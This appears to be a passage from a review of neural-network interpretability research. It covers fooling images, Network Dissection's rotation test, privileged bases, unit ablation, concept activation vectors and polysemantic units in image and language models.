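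The two studies are compatible on the main point. People can often see the orange curve or the red stitching, and this helps them rule out unrelated labels, but they don't treat such a feature as enough to identify a volcano or a baseball.

### Fooling images for newer models

Gupta and colleagues reran both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They also introduced a simpler attack, SPOOF. It starts with a black image, sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random level, keeps the change if it raises the network's confidence in the chosen class, and repeats. Each run of an image through the network counts as one query.

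| Attack and queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, 2,000 (as in 2014) | 90.8% | 51.6% | 79.5% |
| CPPN, 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Direct, 8,000 (as in 2014) | 25.9% | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Direct, 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The figures are median confidences over the 1,000 classes. They show that static works as well as patterns do when the search is longer, although static seemed to fool AlexNet only rarely in the 2014 result. Regular structure therefore makes fooling images easier to find but is not necessary.

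The SPOOF images are nearly blank, with only 1.3% to 3.6% of their pixels changed. Average confidence was 75% for AlexNet, 80% for ResNet-50 and 99% for ViT-B/16, so the medians do not reflect some failures on the first two. ViT-B/16, the newest of the three networks, was the easiest to fool with scattered pixels. Its attention layers are not piecewise linear, so Hein and colleagues' theorem does not cover it, and overconfidence on strange inputs is therefore not limited to ReLU networks. Retraining the last layer did not stop SPOOF when it was allowed up to 150,000 queries.

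Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, connected fooling images with perturbations by looking for a large change to an image that preserves its label, where the usual attack looks for a small change that alters it. Each step raises the network's confidence in the correct class, and a projection keeps the image at least a set distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, the network kept the right label with almost 100% confidence while the pictures became coloured noise. In a pilot study with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on the original pictures to 8% at the largest distance. The network's sustained confidence is more surprising than people's failure, since random noise of the same size reduced their accuracy to 5%.

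An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was just as vulnerable to Borji's attack. Adversarial training controls the output only within a small distance of real images, and the attack's images lie well outside it. Detectors based on confidence flagged none of them. A detector that measured how far an image's activations lay from those of ordinary images flagged all of them, until Borji added that distance to the quantity the attack minimises. The detector then flagged none, and the attack worked as well as before.

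Models that connect images and text have a similar weakness. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a caption by the cosine similarity of their vectors. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) optimised a single image to match the titles of ten famous paintings, including the Mona Lisa and Guernica. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. The unrecognisable image scored at least 0.54 for all ten, so an image search for any of the titles would rank it above the real painting.

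Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to a gap between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors, which limits even a perfect photograph to a score of about 0.3 and lets unnatural images score higher. Reducing the gap made the attack less effective, which supports their explanation. They found that newer models of the same kind are also vulnerable.

The evidence is less direct for models that answer questions in words. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) asked GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus how sure they were about increasingly corrupted photographs. In one example, the stated confidence fell as the picture got worse but was still too high. Those models are several generations old by late 2026. Also, unlike a fooling image, a corrupted photograph still contains something to recognise.

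### What the name of an output unit guarantees

The name of a classifier's output unit has a much firmer basis than any name a researcher gives a hidden unit, because training explicitly pushes the "baseball" output up for pictures of baseballs and down for everything else in the training set. Yet an image of red stitching with no ball, or of static, can drive this output to almost 100%.

Looking at a unit's top images would not reveal this, because in a set of photographs red stitching on white nearly always belongs to a baseball. A baseball detector and a stitching detector would have much the same top images. They differ only on pictures outside the set, such as the ones that evolutionary search finds among all possible pixel values. An output unit's name therefore describes its response well for images like the training data, but a strong response does not prove that the object is there.

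A network can also label an image with high confidence when the logit for that class is not unusually high. For 99% confidence when the other 999 logits are equal, the class's logit must exceed them by 11.5, and an image can produce part of that gap by lowering the other logits.

None of this favours directions over single units. An image optimised for a random combination of units may also lack what the photographs that activate that combination most strongly have in common.

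## The 2017 rotation test and why single units are special

The 2013 comparison relied on people's impressions of rows of images. In *Network Dissection*, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues replaced these impressions with a score. They used it to count how many concepts a layer's units matched, then rotated the layer's axes and counted again.

### Scoring a unit against labelled images

The score requires images in which people have marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into one dataset, Broden, with 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

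For each image, a convolutional unit produces a map with one activation per position. The method then works as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and collect the unit's activations at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the pixels where it reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
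4. For each concept, compare M with the set L of pixels that have this label, and compute the score below.
5. If the unit's best score is above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.
6. Count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in the layer.

The score is the intersection over union, summed over the dataset:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

If the mask and the labelled area each cover 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

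Bau and colleagues checked the automatic names with human raters, who looked at 15 highlighted patches per unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. The network was a copy of AlexNet trained to recognise places. People had found 194 of the 256 units in its fifth layer interpretable. For these, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names other people had written. They accepted only 37% of the automatic names in the first layer, so the method is more reliable for high layers, the layers that the 2013 claim was about.

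### Rotating the fifth layer

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first, claimed in 2013, is that most directions in activation space match some concept, so a unit is interpretable only because almost any direction would be. The second is that directions that match a concept are unusual, and training aligns them with the units. If the first is right, rotating the axes should change which concepts have detectors but not how many. If the second is right, rotation should reduce the number of concepts with detectors.

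They tested this on the fifth layer of AlexNet, trained on Places205, a dataset of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. They picked a random rotation Q of the layer's 256-dimensional space and replaced its output f(x) with Qf(x), so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. The number of concepts fell gradually as they rotated the axes further towards Q.

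The rotated layer contains the same information as the original, since the next layer's weights can undo the rotation Q. A network can therefore classify images equally well whether or not its individual units match concepts.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two more copies of AlexNet, one trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and one on ImageNet. Both networks lost detectors, and the Places365 network lost more, though it also had more to begin with. So the loss doesn't depend on one unlucky rotation or on training with scenes, and it also occurs in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet like the one in the 2013 paper.

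Zhou and colleagues also retrained the last three layers of the places network on rotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation. Brown and colleagues found that retraining could not repair the damage from rotations, but they rotated the weighted sums before the ReLU, which then set different values to zero. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations after the ReLU and pooling, just before a fully connected layer whose weights can undo the rotation.

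### Why the random directions of 2013 still looked readable

The rows of top images from 2013 and the scores from 2017 are compatible because they measure different parts of a direction's response. A row of top images covers the few strongest responses. The mask used for the 2017 scores covers the top 0.5% of all positions, an average of nearly one position per image in AlexNet's fifth layer.

Suppose one unit responds only to dogs and another only to cars. There are 100 image patches of dogs and 100 of cars, and each unit's activations for its own object are spread evenly from 0 to 10. We can compare the dog unit with the direction that weights the dog unit by 0.8 and the car unit by 0.6.

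| | Dog unit | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 strongest patches | All dogs | All dogs |
| 83 strongest patches | 83 dogs | 50 dogs, 33 cars |
| IoU with "dog" for those 83 | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Cars have a readout of at most 0.6 × 10 = 6 along the mixed direction, and a quarter of the dogs exceed this. Someone looking at only the top images would therefore call both the unit and the direction dog detectors. The two differ only further down the ranking, where cars start to appear for the direction. A random direction in a layer of 256 units mixes many more kinds of patch, so its score can easily drop below 0.04.

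Zhou and colleagues found that, after rotation, the best direction for "head" had top patches that looked highly consistent, but it scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. The 2013 observation that random directions have readable top images was therefore correct, but this doesn't make those directions as good at detecting concepts as single units.

### How much the lost detectors prove

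A threshold of 0.04 is very lenient. If a mask and a concept cover equal areas, they need to share only 7.7% of their pixels to reach it, so more than nine-tenths of what a "dog detector" marks may not be dog. This is still much better than chance, since a random mask would share 0.5% of its pixels with a concept that covers 0.5% of the images. Zhou and colleagues found that the best units in newer networks, such as detectors for buses and aeroplanes, scored above 0.25, which means an overlap of more than 40% if the areas are equal. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figure of 80%.

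The test also uses a fixed list of concepts, the labels in Broden. A direction that responds to "spread shapes", one of the descriptions from 2013, is not counted if Broden has no such label. The same is true of units, so a short list lowers both counts. It could create a false difference only if units tended to match properties that Broden includes, while rotated axes tended to match visible properties that it lacks. That is possible, because Broden's labels are close to the categories that the networks learned to recognise.

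The number of distinct concepts also falls when several directions pick out the same one. In a purely local code for ten digits, each random direction would pick out one digit, but ten independent directions would cover only about 6.5 different digits on average, a 35% drop caused entirely by duplicates. Duplicates could account for some of the 80%, but probably not most of it.

The test gives good evidence against the claim that there is "no distinction" between units and random directions in these layers. It does not refute the weaker claim that combinations of units can also carry meaning, since the rotated layer still had detectors for a fifth as many concepts as the original. It also does not establish that a network uses a unit for the concept that unit is named after. Researchers test that by removing units.

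### Why ReLU singles out the unit axes

Bau and colleagues showed that units are special but did not identify the cause. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proposed that the cause is the activation function, which a layer applies to each unit separately. Only some changes to the axes pass through ReLU without loss.

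Swapping two units gives the same result before or after ReLU. The vector (3, −2) becomes (3, 0) after ReLU and then (0, 3) after the swap, and swapping first also gives (0, 3). Multiplying a unit by a positive number also gives the same result before or after ReLU, because it does not change the sign.

Rotation is different. Take the vector (0, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and turn it by 45 degrees before the ReLU:

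1. The rotation gives (−0.71, 0.71).
2. ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, leaving (0, 0.71).
3. Rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5), not (0, 1).

No matrix B applied after ReLU can match the result of rotating before ReLU on every input. To match on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), B must map (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) to (0, 0.71). Since B is linear, it must then map (1, 1) to the sum of those outputs, (0.71, 1.41). But rotating (1, 1) and then applying ReLU gives (0, 1.41).

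Godfrey and colleagues proved that the only invertible matrices that pass through ReLU in this sense are those that reorder the units and scale each by a positive factor. ReLU therefore makes the unit axes special. If a layer has no activation function, every invertible matrix passes through, and no set of axes is special.

This suggests removing the ReLU and repeating the rotation test. Godfrey and colleagues compared three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was ResNet-50, in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input and then applies a ReLU to the sum. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without this final ReLU, and the third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also lacks it.

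| Network | ReLU on block output | Effect of rotation on interpretable units |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | No drop |
| ConvNeXt | No | More |

The two versions of ResNet-50 are the most informative comparison, because they differ mainly in the ReLU. They also extend the 2017 result to a deeper network than AlexNet. However, both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer interpretable units on any set of axes, so rotation could eliminate fewer of them. The symmetry argument also doesn't explain the increase for ConvNeXt, because under that argument rotation should make no difference there.

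Researchers call a basis privileged if the architecture or training treats it differently from a random rotation. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a privileged basis encourages features to align with units, but they often don't. Zhou and colleagues found an example when they added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, to AlexNet. Accuracy hardly changed, but the number of detectors fell substantially even though the ReLUs were still there. They suspected that evening out the scales makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it learns.

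*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the activation function's role more directly, using functions whose special directions differ from the unit axes. The activations tended to gather around those directions, wherever they pointed. This supports the idea that activation functions cause the alignment, and means the unit axes matter in ordinary networks because ReLU acts along them.

### Do separately trained networks find the same units?

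If ReLU encourages networks to align features with units, separately trained networks might end up with matching units. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one small network to the later layers of another through a connecting layer. When this layer could compute any weighted sums, the combined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tested. So much of the difference between the networks was in the order and scale of their units, but the units did not match one to one.

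Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that, under strict conditions, the single units of two networks must match. Suppose linear maps (plus constants) translate one network's weighted sums into the other's at two neighbouring layers. Each ReLU puts a kink in the function between these layers where its unit's weighted sum crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove a kink. The kinks of the two networks must therefore coincide, which forces each unit to match a unit in the other network, apart from scaling. This applies only to units used in the task, meaning those that the inputs push both above and below zero and that have nonzero weight in the next layer. Harder tasks need more such units. Real networks satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Yamins and Nayebi give weaker bounds for that case.

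Brains seem to have preferred axes too. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) compared individual response patterns instead of just the distances between whole patterns of activity. They found consistent axes across people, across artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. The networks had no human priorities built in, so the biological importance of faces or food cannot be the only reason for such axes.

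Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether these axes help performance. They trained 180 image classifiers, pushing one layer of each towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away. This fits the idea that certain axes work better with ReLU, but the measure of alignment also reflects the layers' overall similarity. Pushing a network away from a good representation may therefore have reduced its accuracy for reasons unrelated to its axes.

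### Language models and the effect of the optimiser

Transformer language models have a residual stream, a vector for each piece of text to which every layer adds its output. No activation function acts on this vector directly. Layers read from it and write to it through weight matrices, so one can rotate the vector and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's output. The vector's axes should therefore be arbitrary.

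Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that features do not point in random directions. If they did, each feature would be spread over all coordinates, and the values would roughly follow a normal distribution. Instead, in a model with 200 million weights, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a few extreme values dominate. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

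They then looked for the cause by elimination. They replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because rotating the trained model barely affected its performance. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. The extreme values appeared on the axes that the layers used for computation and no longer on those of the residual stream. By this point, they thought the most likely cause was Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights.

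Adam changes each weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε),

where η sets the step size, m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and its square, and ε is a small constant. With a steady gradient of (4, 1), m is (4, 1) and √v is also (4, 1), so both weights change by about the same amount and the step points along (1, 1), 31 degrees away from the gradient. On axes rotated so that the gradient lies along the first one, the step would follow the gradient exactly. Adam's path thus depends on the choice of axes. Plain gradient descent, in which the step is proportional to the gradient, takes the same path on any rotated axes.

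Later experiments support this explanation. In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024), Caples and Neuhaus reproduced the extreme values in a model with 12 million weights and found no privileged basis when they trained it with plain gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its averages on rotated axes, which almost eliminated the extreme values. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that a larger ε also reduces them. This is expected, because a larger ε makes Adam's divisor more similar for all weights.

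Extreme values make an axis unusual but not necessarily meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for meaning by applying the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models. They matched each unit of another model, or each small region of a brain scan, to the single axis that correlated with it best on some sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences.

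| Compared with | Model's own axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain scans, first experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain scans, second experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small, but all 12 models had higher average correlations on their own axes in each comparison. On average, the models' own axes also matched linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, better than rotated axes did. The 2021 study of BERT, which found no advantage for units, was so small that it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

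De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best rotation. It matched every target better than the models' own axes did, much better for other models and linguistic properties and somewhat better for brain scans. They call the axes "partially canonical". In image networks, the units come much closer to the best rotation. Most of the axes' advantage in language models comes from training. For pairs of models that differed only in their random start and the order of their data, it averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 after it.

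A single coordinate of a language model's residual stream is therefore slightly more informative than a random direction, but much less informative than a well-chosen one. De Varda and colleagues also stress that even a privileged axis can respond to several unrelated things.

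## What one unit does and what its label is worth, from 2017

A unit can match a concept closely and still have little effect on the network's answers. To test whether a network depends on a unit, researchers ablate (remove) it, usually by setting its output to zero for every image, and measure how much accuracy falls.

### Removing units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They scored each unit with a selectivity index,

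(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ₂ its average for all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to a single class and 0 for one that responds equally to all. CIFAR-10 has four classes of furry animals, so a perfect fur detector might average 6 on each of these and 0 on the other six classes. Then μ₁ is 6, μ₂ is (3 × 6)/9 = 2, and the index is 0.5.

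Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

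Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depended heavily on a few units did worse on new images. Networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers then trained 200 networks of the same design on the same correctly labelled photographs. The five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units, for example by activation maximisation, may be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for classes and left open whether the result applies to features such as fur.

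Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage done by removing a single unit. They removed one unit, a channel that responds to beds, from the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the fifth-layer units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

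Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that selective units did not matter more for overall accuracy. But a unit's selectivity predicted how much accuracy would fall for the worst-affected class, and its match with labelled concepts helped predict which class that would be. A simple classifier using only these matches named the right class, out of 365, for 38.7% of the units in networks it had not been trained on. This connects the labels from network dissection to what the units do.

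The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, so these figures need a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. This did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit did. Chance inflates both results in the same way, so it does not explain the difference. In the earlier rotation test, units matched concepts better than random directions did, and this test shows that specific classes also depend on units more.

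In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the "ski resort" class in training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on other images.

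| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance is 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units therefore carry most of what the network needs to recognise ski resorts. Other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

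The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and removing these four lowered accuracy to 64.0%. None of them is a ski resort detector. The network recognises the scene from a combination of units, each of which has a readable label, so in this case both the single units and their combination carry meaning.

Bau and colleagues also changed units in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces pictures from random numbers. In a GAN trained on photographs of churches, removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" cut the area covered by trees by 53.3%, and the network filled in the buildings behind them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. The effect of the door units therefore depends on the activity of other units at the same place.

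### What removal leaves open

Ablation can make an important property look useless. Suppose two units detect snow and the next layer needs a signal from only one of them. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both stops the network from recognising snow. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some features are redundantly present in several units. It also found units that matter for most classes, for a few, or for none.

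Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised another problem. A network that loses a unit has learned to work with that unit, so the damage does not tell us whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. To test this, they controlled selectivity during training by minimising

classification loss − α × average selectivity index.

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. With α = 0, a ResNet-18 had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, but accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5.

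A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity from the unit axes to other directions. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it stayed about the same. So the networks had not simply moved their selectivity to other directions, though combinations of units in those two layers may have kept some of the class selectivity that single units lost.

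These results are compatible with the damage that Zhou and Bau measured. Ordinary training produces units that particular classes depend on, but a network can learn the task about as well with much less selective units. The removal results therefore describe how a given trained network works, and another good classifier could work differently.

Class selectivity also differs from having a clear meaning. The perfect fur detector scores only 0.5 on the index even though its label is exactly right, and a penalty on selectivity would discourage such a unit. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched concepts were important for many classes, and that units important for only one class or none were harder to interpret. So evidence against class-selective units is not necessarily evidence against units that detect fur, snow or wheels.

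### How much of a concept fits in one unit

A network may depend on a "dog" unit even though most of its information about dogs is in other units. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) measured this by comparing the best single unit for each concept with a weighted combination of all units in the layer. It used Broden, the labelled images from network dissection, and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

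To mark where a concept appears, they give each unit the same kind of threshold as in network dissection. At each position, they then add up the weights of all units above their thresholds:

score = Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ].

Here Aₖ is the activation of unit k, Tₖ is its threshold, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Positions with a positive score belong to the predicted area. The weights come from training on labelled images, and the test uses other images. For the second task, deciding whether an image contains the concept at all, they weight each unit's average activation instead.

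In the fifth layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when marking areas and for 88.1% when classifying images. A single unit is a combination with one non-zero weight, so with enough training data a combination should rarely do worse. Most of the exceptions involved concepts with very few training examples or very small objects. The size of the gain is more informative than these percentages. Combinations improved results by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and five to six in networks trained without them.

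The number of units needed varied with the task and the kind of concept. For marking areas, performance peaked with 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classifying images, scenes needed about 15 units, and most other kinds of concept needed about 50 of the layer's 256. The score for marking areas uses only images that contain the concept, so it doesn't penalise a detector for responding to images without it. The classification task does count such false alarms, and combinations of units did even better there.

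Single units were also shared between concepts. Unit 66, for example, responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. A unit like this may still have one meaning, such as "torso of a farm animal", that isn't on the list of concepts.

The two ways of reading a layer overlap. For 82% of the concepts, units that detected the concept well on their own also tended to get larger positive weights in the combination. So the best "dog" unit is usually part, but not all, of the network's representation of dogs.

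Fong and Vedaldi also found that top images make such a unit look better than it is. On many photographs of dogs, the best dog unit marked none of the dog, often because its activation never reached the threshold. They suggested sorting all images of a concept by how well the unit marks it and showing one from each tenth of the range. Most of these examples were still readable with the combination of units, but only the higher-ranked ones were readable with the best single unit.

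### Testing a concept as a direction

A trained combination shows that information about a concept is present in a layer, but not that the network uses it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test that starts with a concept chosen by a person. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the method works as follows:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images.
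2. Record the activations of one layer for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped images, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how the zebra logit changes when the activations move slightly along v. This is the inner product of v with the logit's gradient.
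5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the result is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient of the zebra logit is (2, −1), and the stripes vector v is (0.6, 0.8). The inner product is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards stripes raises the zebra logit, although raising unit 2 alone would lower it. The effect of a single unit can therefore differ in sign from the effect of a concept it contributes to.

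Any set of images produces a direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and kept only concepts whose average score differed significantly from 0.5. This removed a misleading result in which dots seemed important for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. Stripes for zebras and red for fire engines both passed the test.

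They also tested the method on networks for which they could work out the right answer. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with the name of a class written on them. In some training sets, the written name was often wrong. They then removed the names from the test pictures to see whether each network had relied on the object or the text, and the concept scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who instead looked at maps of the most influential pixels correctly identified whether the object or the text mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

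The score counts how often a concept raises the logit but ignores by how much, so a concept that raises it very slightly for every zebra gets 100%. The score also relies on the gradient, which describes only a small step, whereas removing a unit is a large change. The concept's direction depends on the images people choose to train it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes along a direction trained on photographs of CEOs, pinstripes came first, probably because of the suits and ties in the photographs.

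### Units with several meanings

Some units, called polysemantic, respond strongly to things that have nothing obvious in common. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Images made by activation maximisation for this unit contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars share. The same network also has a unit that responds to dogs' heads whether they face left or right, but one label describes both cases.

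A polysemantic unit can easily get a wrong label. If it responds to both cat faces and car fronts, but more strongly to cat faces, the images that activate it most may all be cats, and an observer will call it a cat detector. Removing the unit will then lower accuracy on the cat classes, which seems to confirm the label. It will also lower accuracy on cars, but the observer will only see this by checking the other classes.

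Polysemantic units also make it harder to trace a network's computation. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is that networks represent more features than they have units. In *PURE*, Dreyer (2024) describes a method for splitting such a unit into several features with one meaning each, and reports that the method separates the meanings better than methods based on unit activations.

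Olah and colleagues nevertheless think that most units, or in some cases other directions, are understandable. Their best-documented example is a family of units in an early layer that detect curves. Images optimised to activate these units show curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most. Photographs that activate them moderately contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. When the researchers rotated a picture, one unit gradually stopped responding and the next in the family started. The weights from the previous layer are arranged along a curve, and later units use the output to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set the weights by hand according to their explanation and got similar behaviour. They still couldn't rule out that something else occasionally activates these units.

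Evidence this detailed is much harder to get for units in later layers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. According to a summary by OpenAI, CLIP's developer, one unit responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These inputs look different but share a theme, so grouping this unit with the one that responds to cats and cars would be misleading.

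CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers found no unit for San Francisco. The city also did not seem to break down into units for things like "California" and "city". The researchers suspect that CLIP represents it as a direction or in some more complicated way. Failing to find a unit for a concept is therefore not evidence that the network lacks the concept.

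A short label can also hide much of what a unit responds to. CLIP has a "Middle East" unit that is also associated with terrorism, which matters for understanding how the network treats pictures of people from the region. Goh and colleagues noticed that some units respond to different things at medium and high activation, so a label based on the strongest responses doesn't cover the medium ones.

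### Labels on altered images

Adversarial perturbations are a harder test of a label because they change a unit's response while leaving the visible content of the image almost the same. Bau and colleagues took a photograph that VGG-16 had correctly labelled a ski resort and altered it imperceptibly until the network labelled it a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, while units for beds, people's heads and sofas responded more, in places where none of these appeared. Across 1,000 images, the units that changed most were the ones that mattered most for the original and target classes.

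This is partly expected. If 20 units carry most of the information about a class, an attack that changes the network's prediction will usually have to change those units. But the result also shows that a unit's label can correctly describe its role in the network and still be wrong about the picture. The "bed" unit continues to push the network towards "bedroom" even when the picture contains no bed.

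In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su and colleagues checked whether units that seem to detect objects or object parts in ordinary photographs also do so in adversarial images. The adversarial images that strongly activated a unit generally did not contain the object or part shared by the photographs that activated it most. They concluded that such units respond to patches that happen to be useful for telling classes apart, rather than truly detecting objects or parts.

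That conclusion depends on how strictly one defines "detect." A label that fails on adversarial images can still be reliable on ordinary photographs, just as an output unit's name can.

The same problem affects directions, though perhaps differently. Kim and colleagues made adversarial images that GoogLeNet labelled as zebras, some from noise and some from photographs of other things. The concept scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The attack had apparently raised the zebra logit without reproducing the usual pattern of concepts. They suggested that such a mismatch could trigger a warning, but said it may not be an adequate defence. An attacker who knows about the check could probably optimise the images to pass it too.

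An attacker may be able to fool CLIP with only pen and paper. One of its units responds to both piggy banks and the text "$$$". Adding that text to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The added text is easy to see, so it is not an adversarial perturbation in the 2013 sense. The attack works because the unit responds to both pictures and writing, which is also why "finance" is a good label for it.

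### Synthetic images and other collections

Olah and colleagues argue that activation maximisation establishes a causal link, because everything in the optimised picture is there to raise the unit's activation. This seems to avoid the weaknesses of top images, but a picture that causes a strong response need not resemble the photographs that normally do so, as fooling images had already shown for output units.

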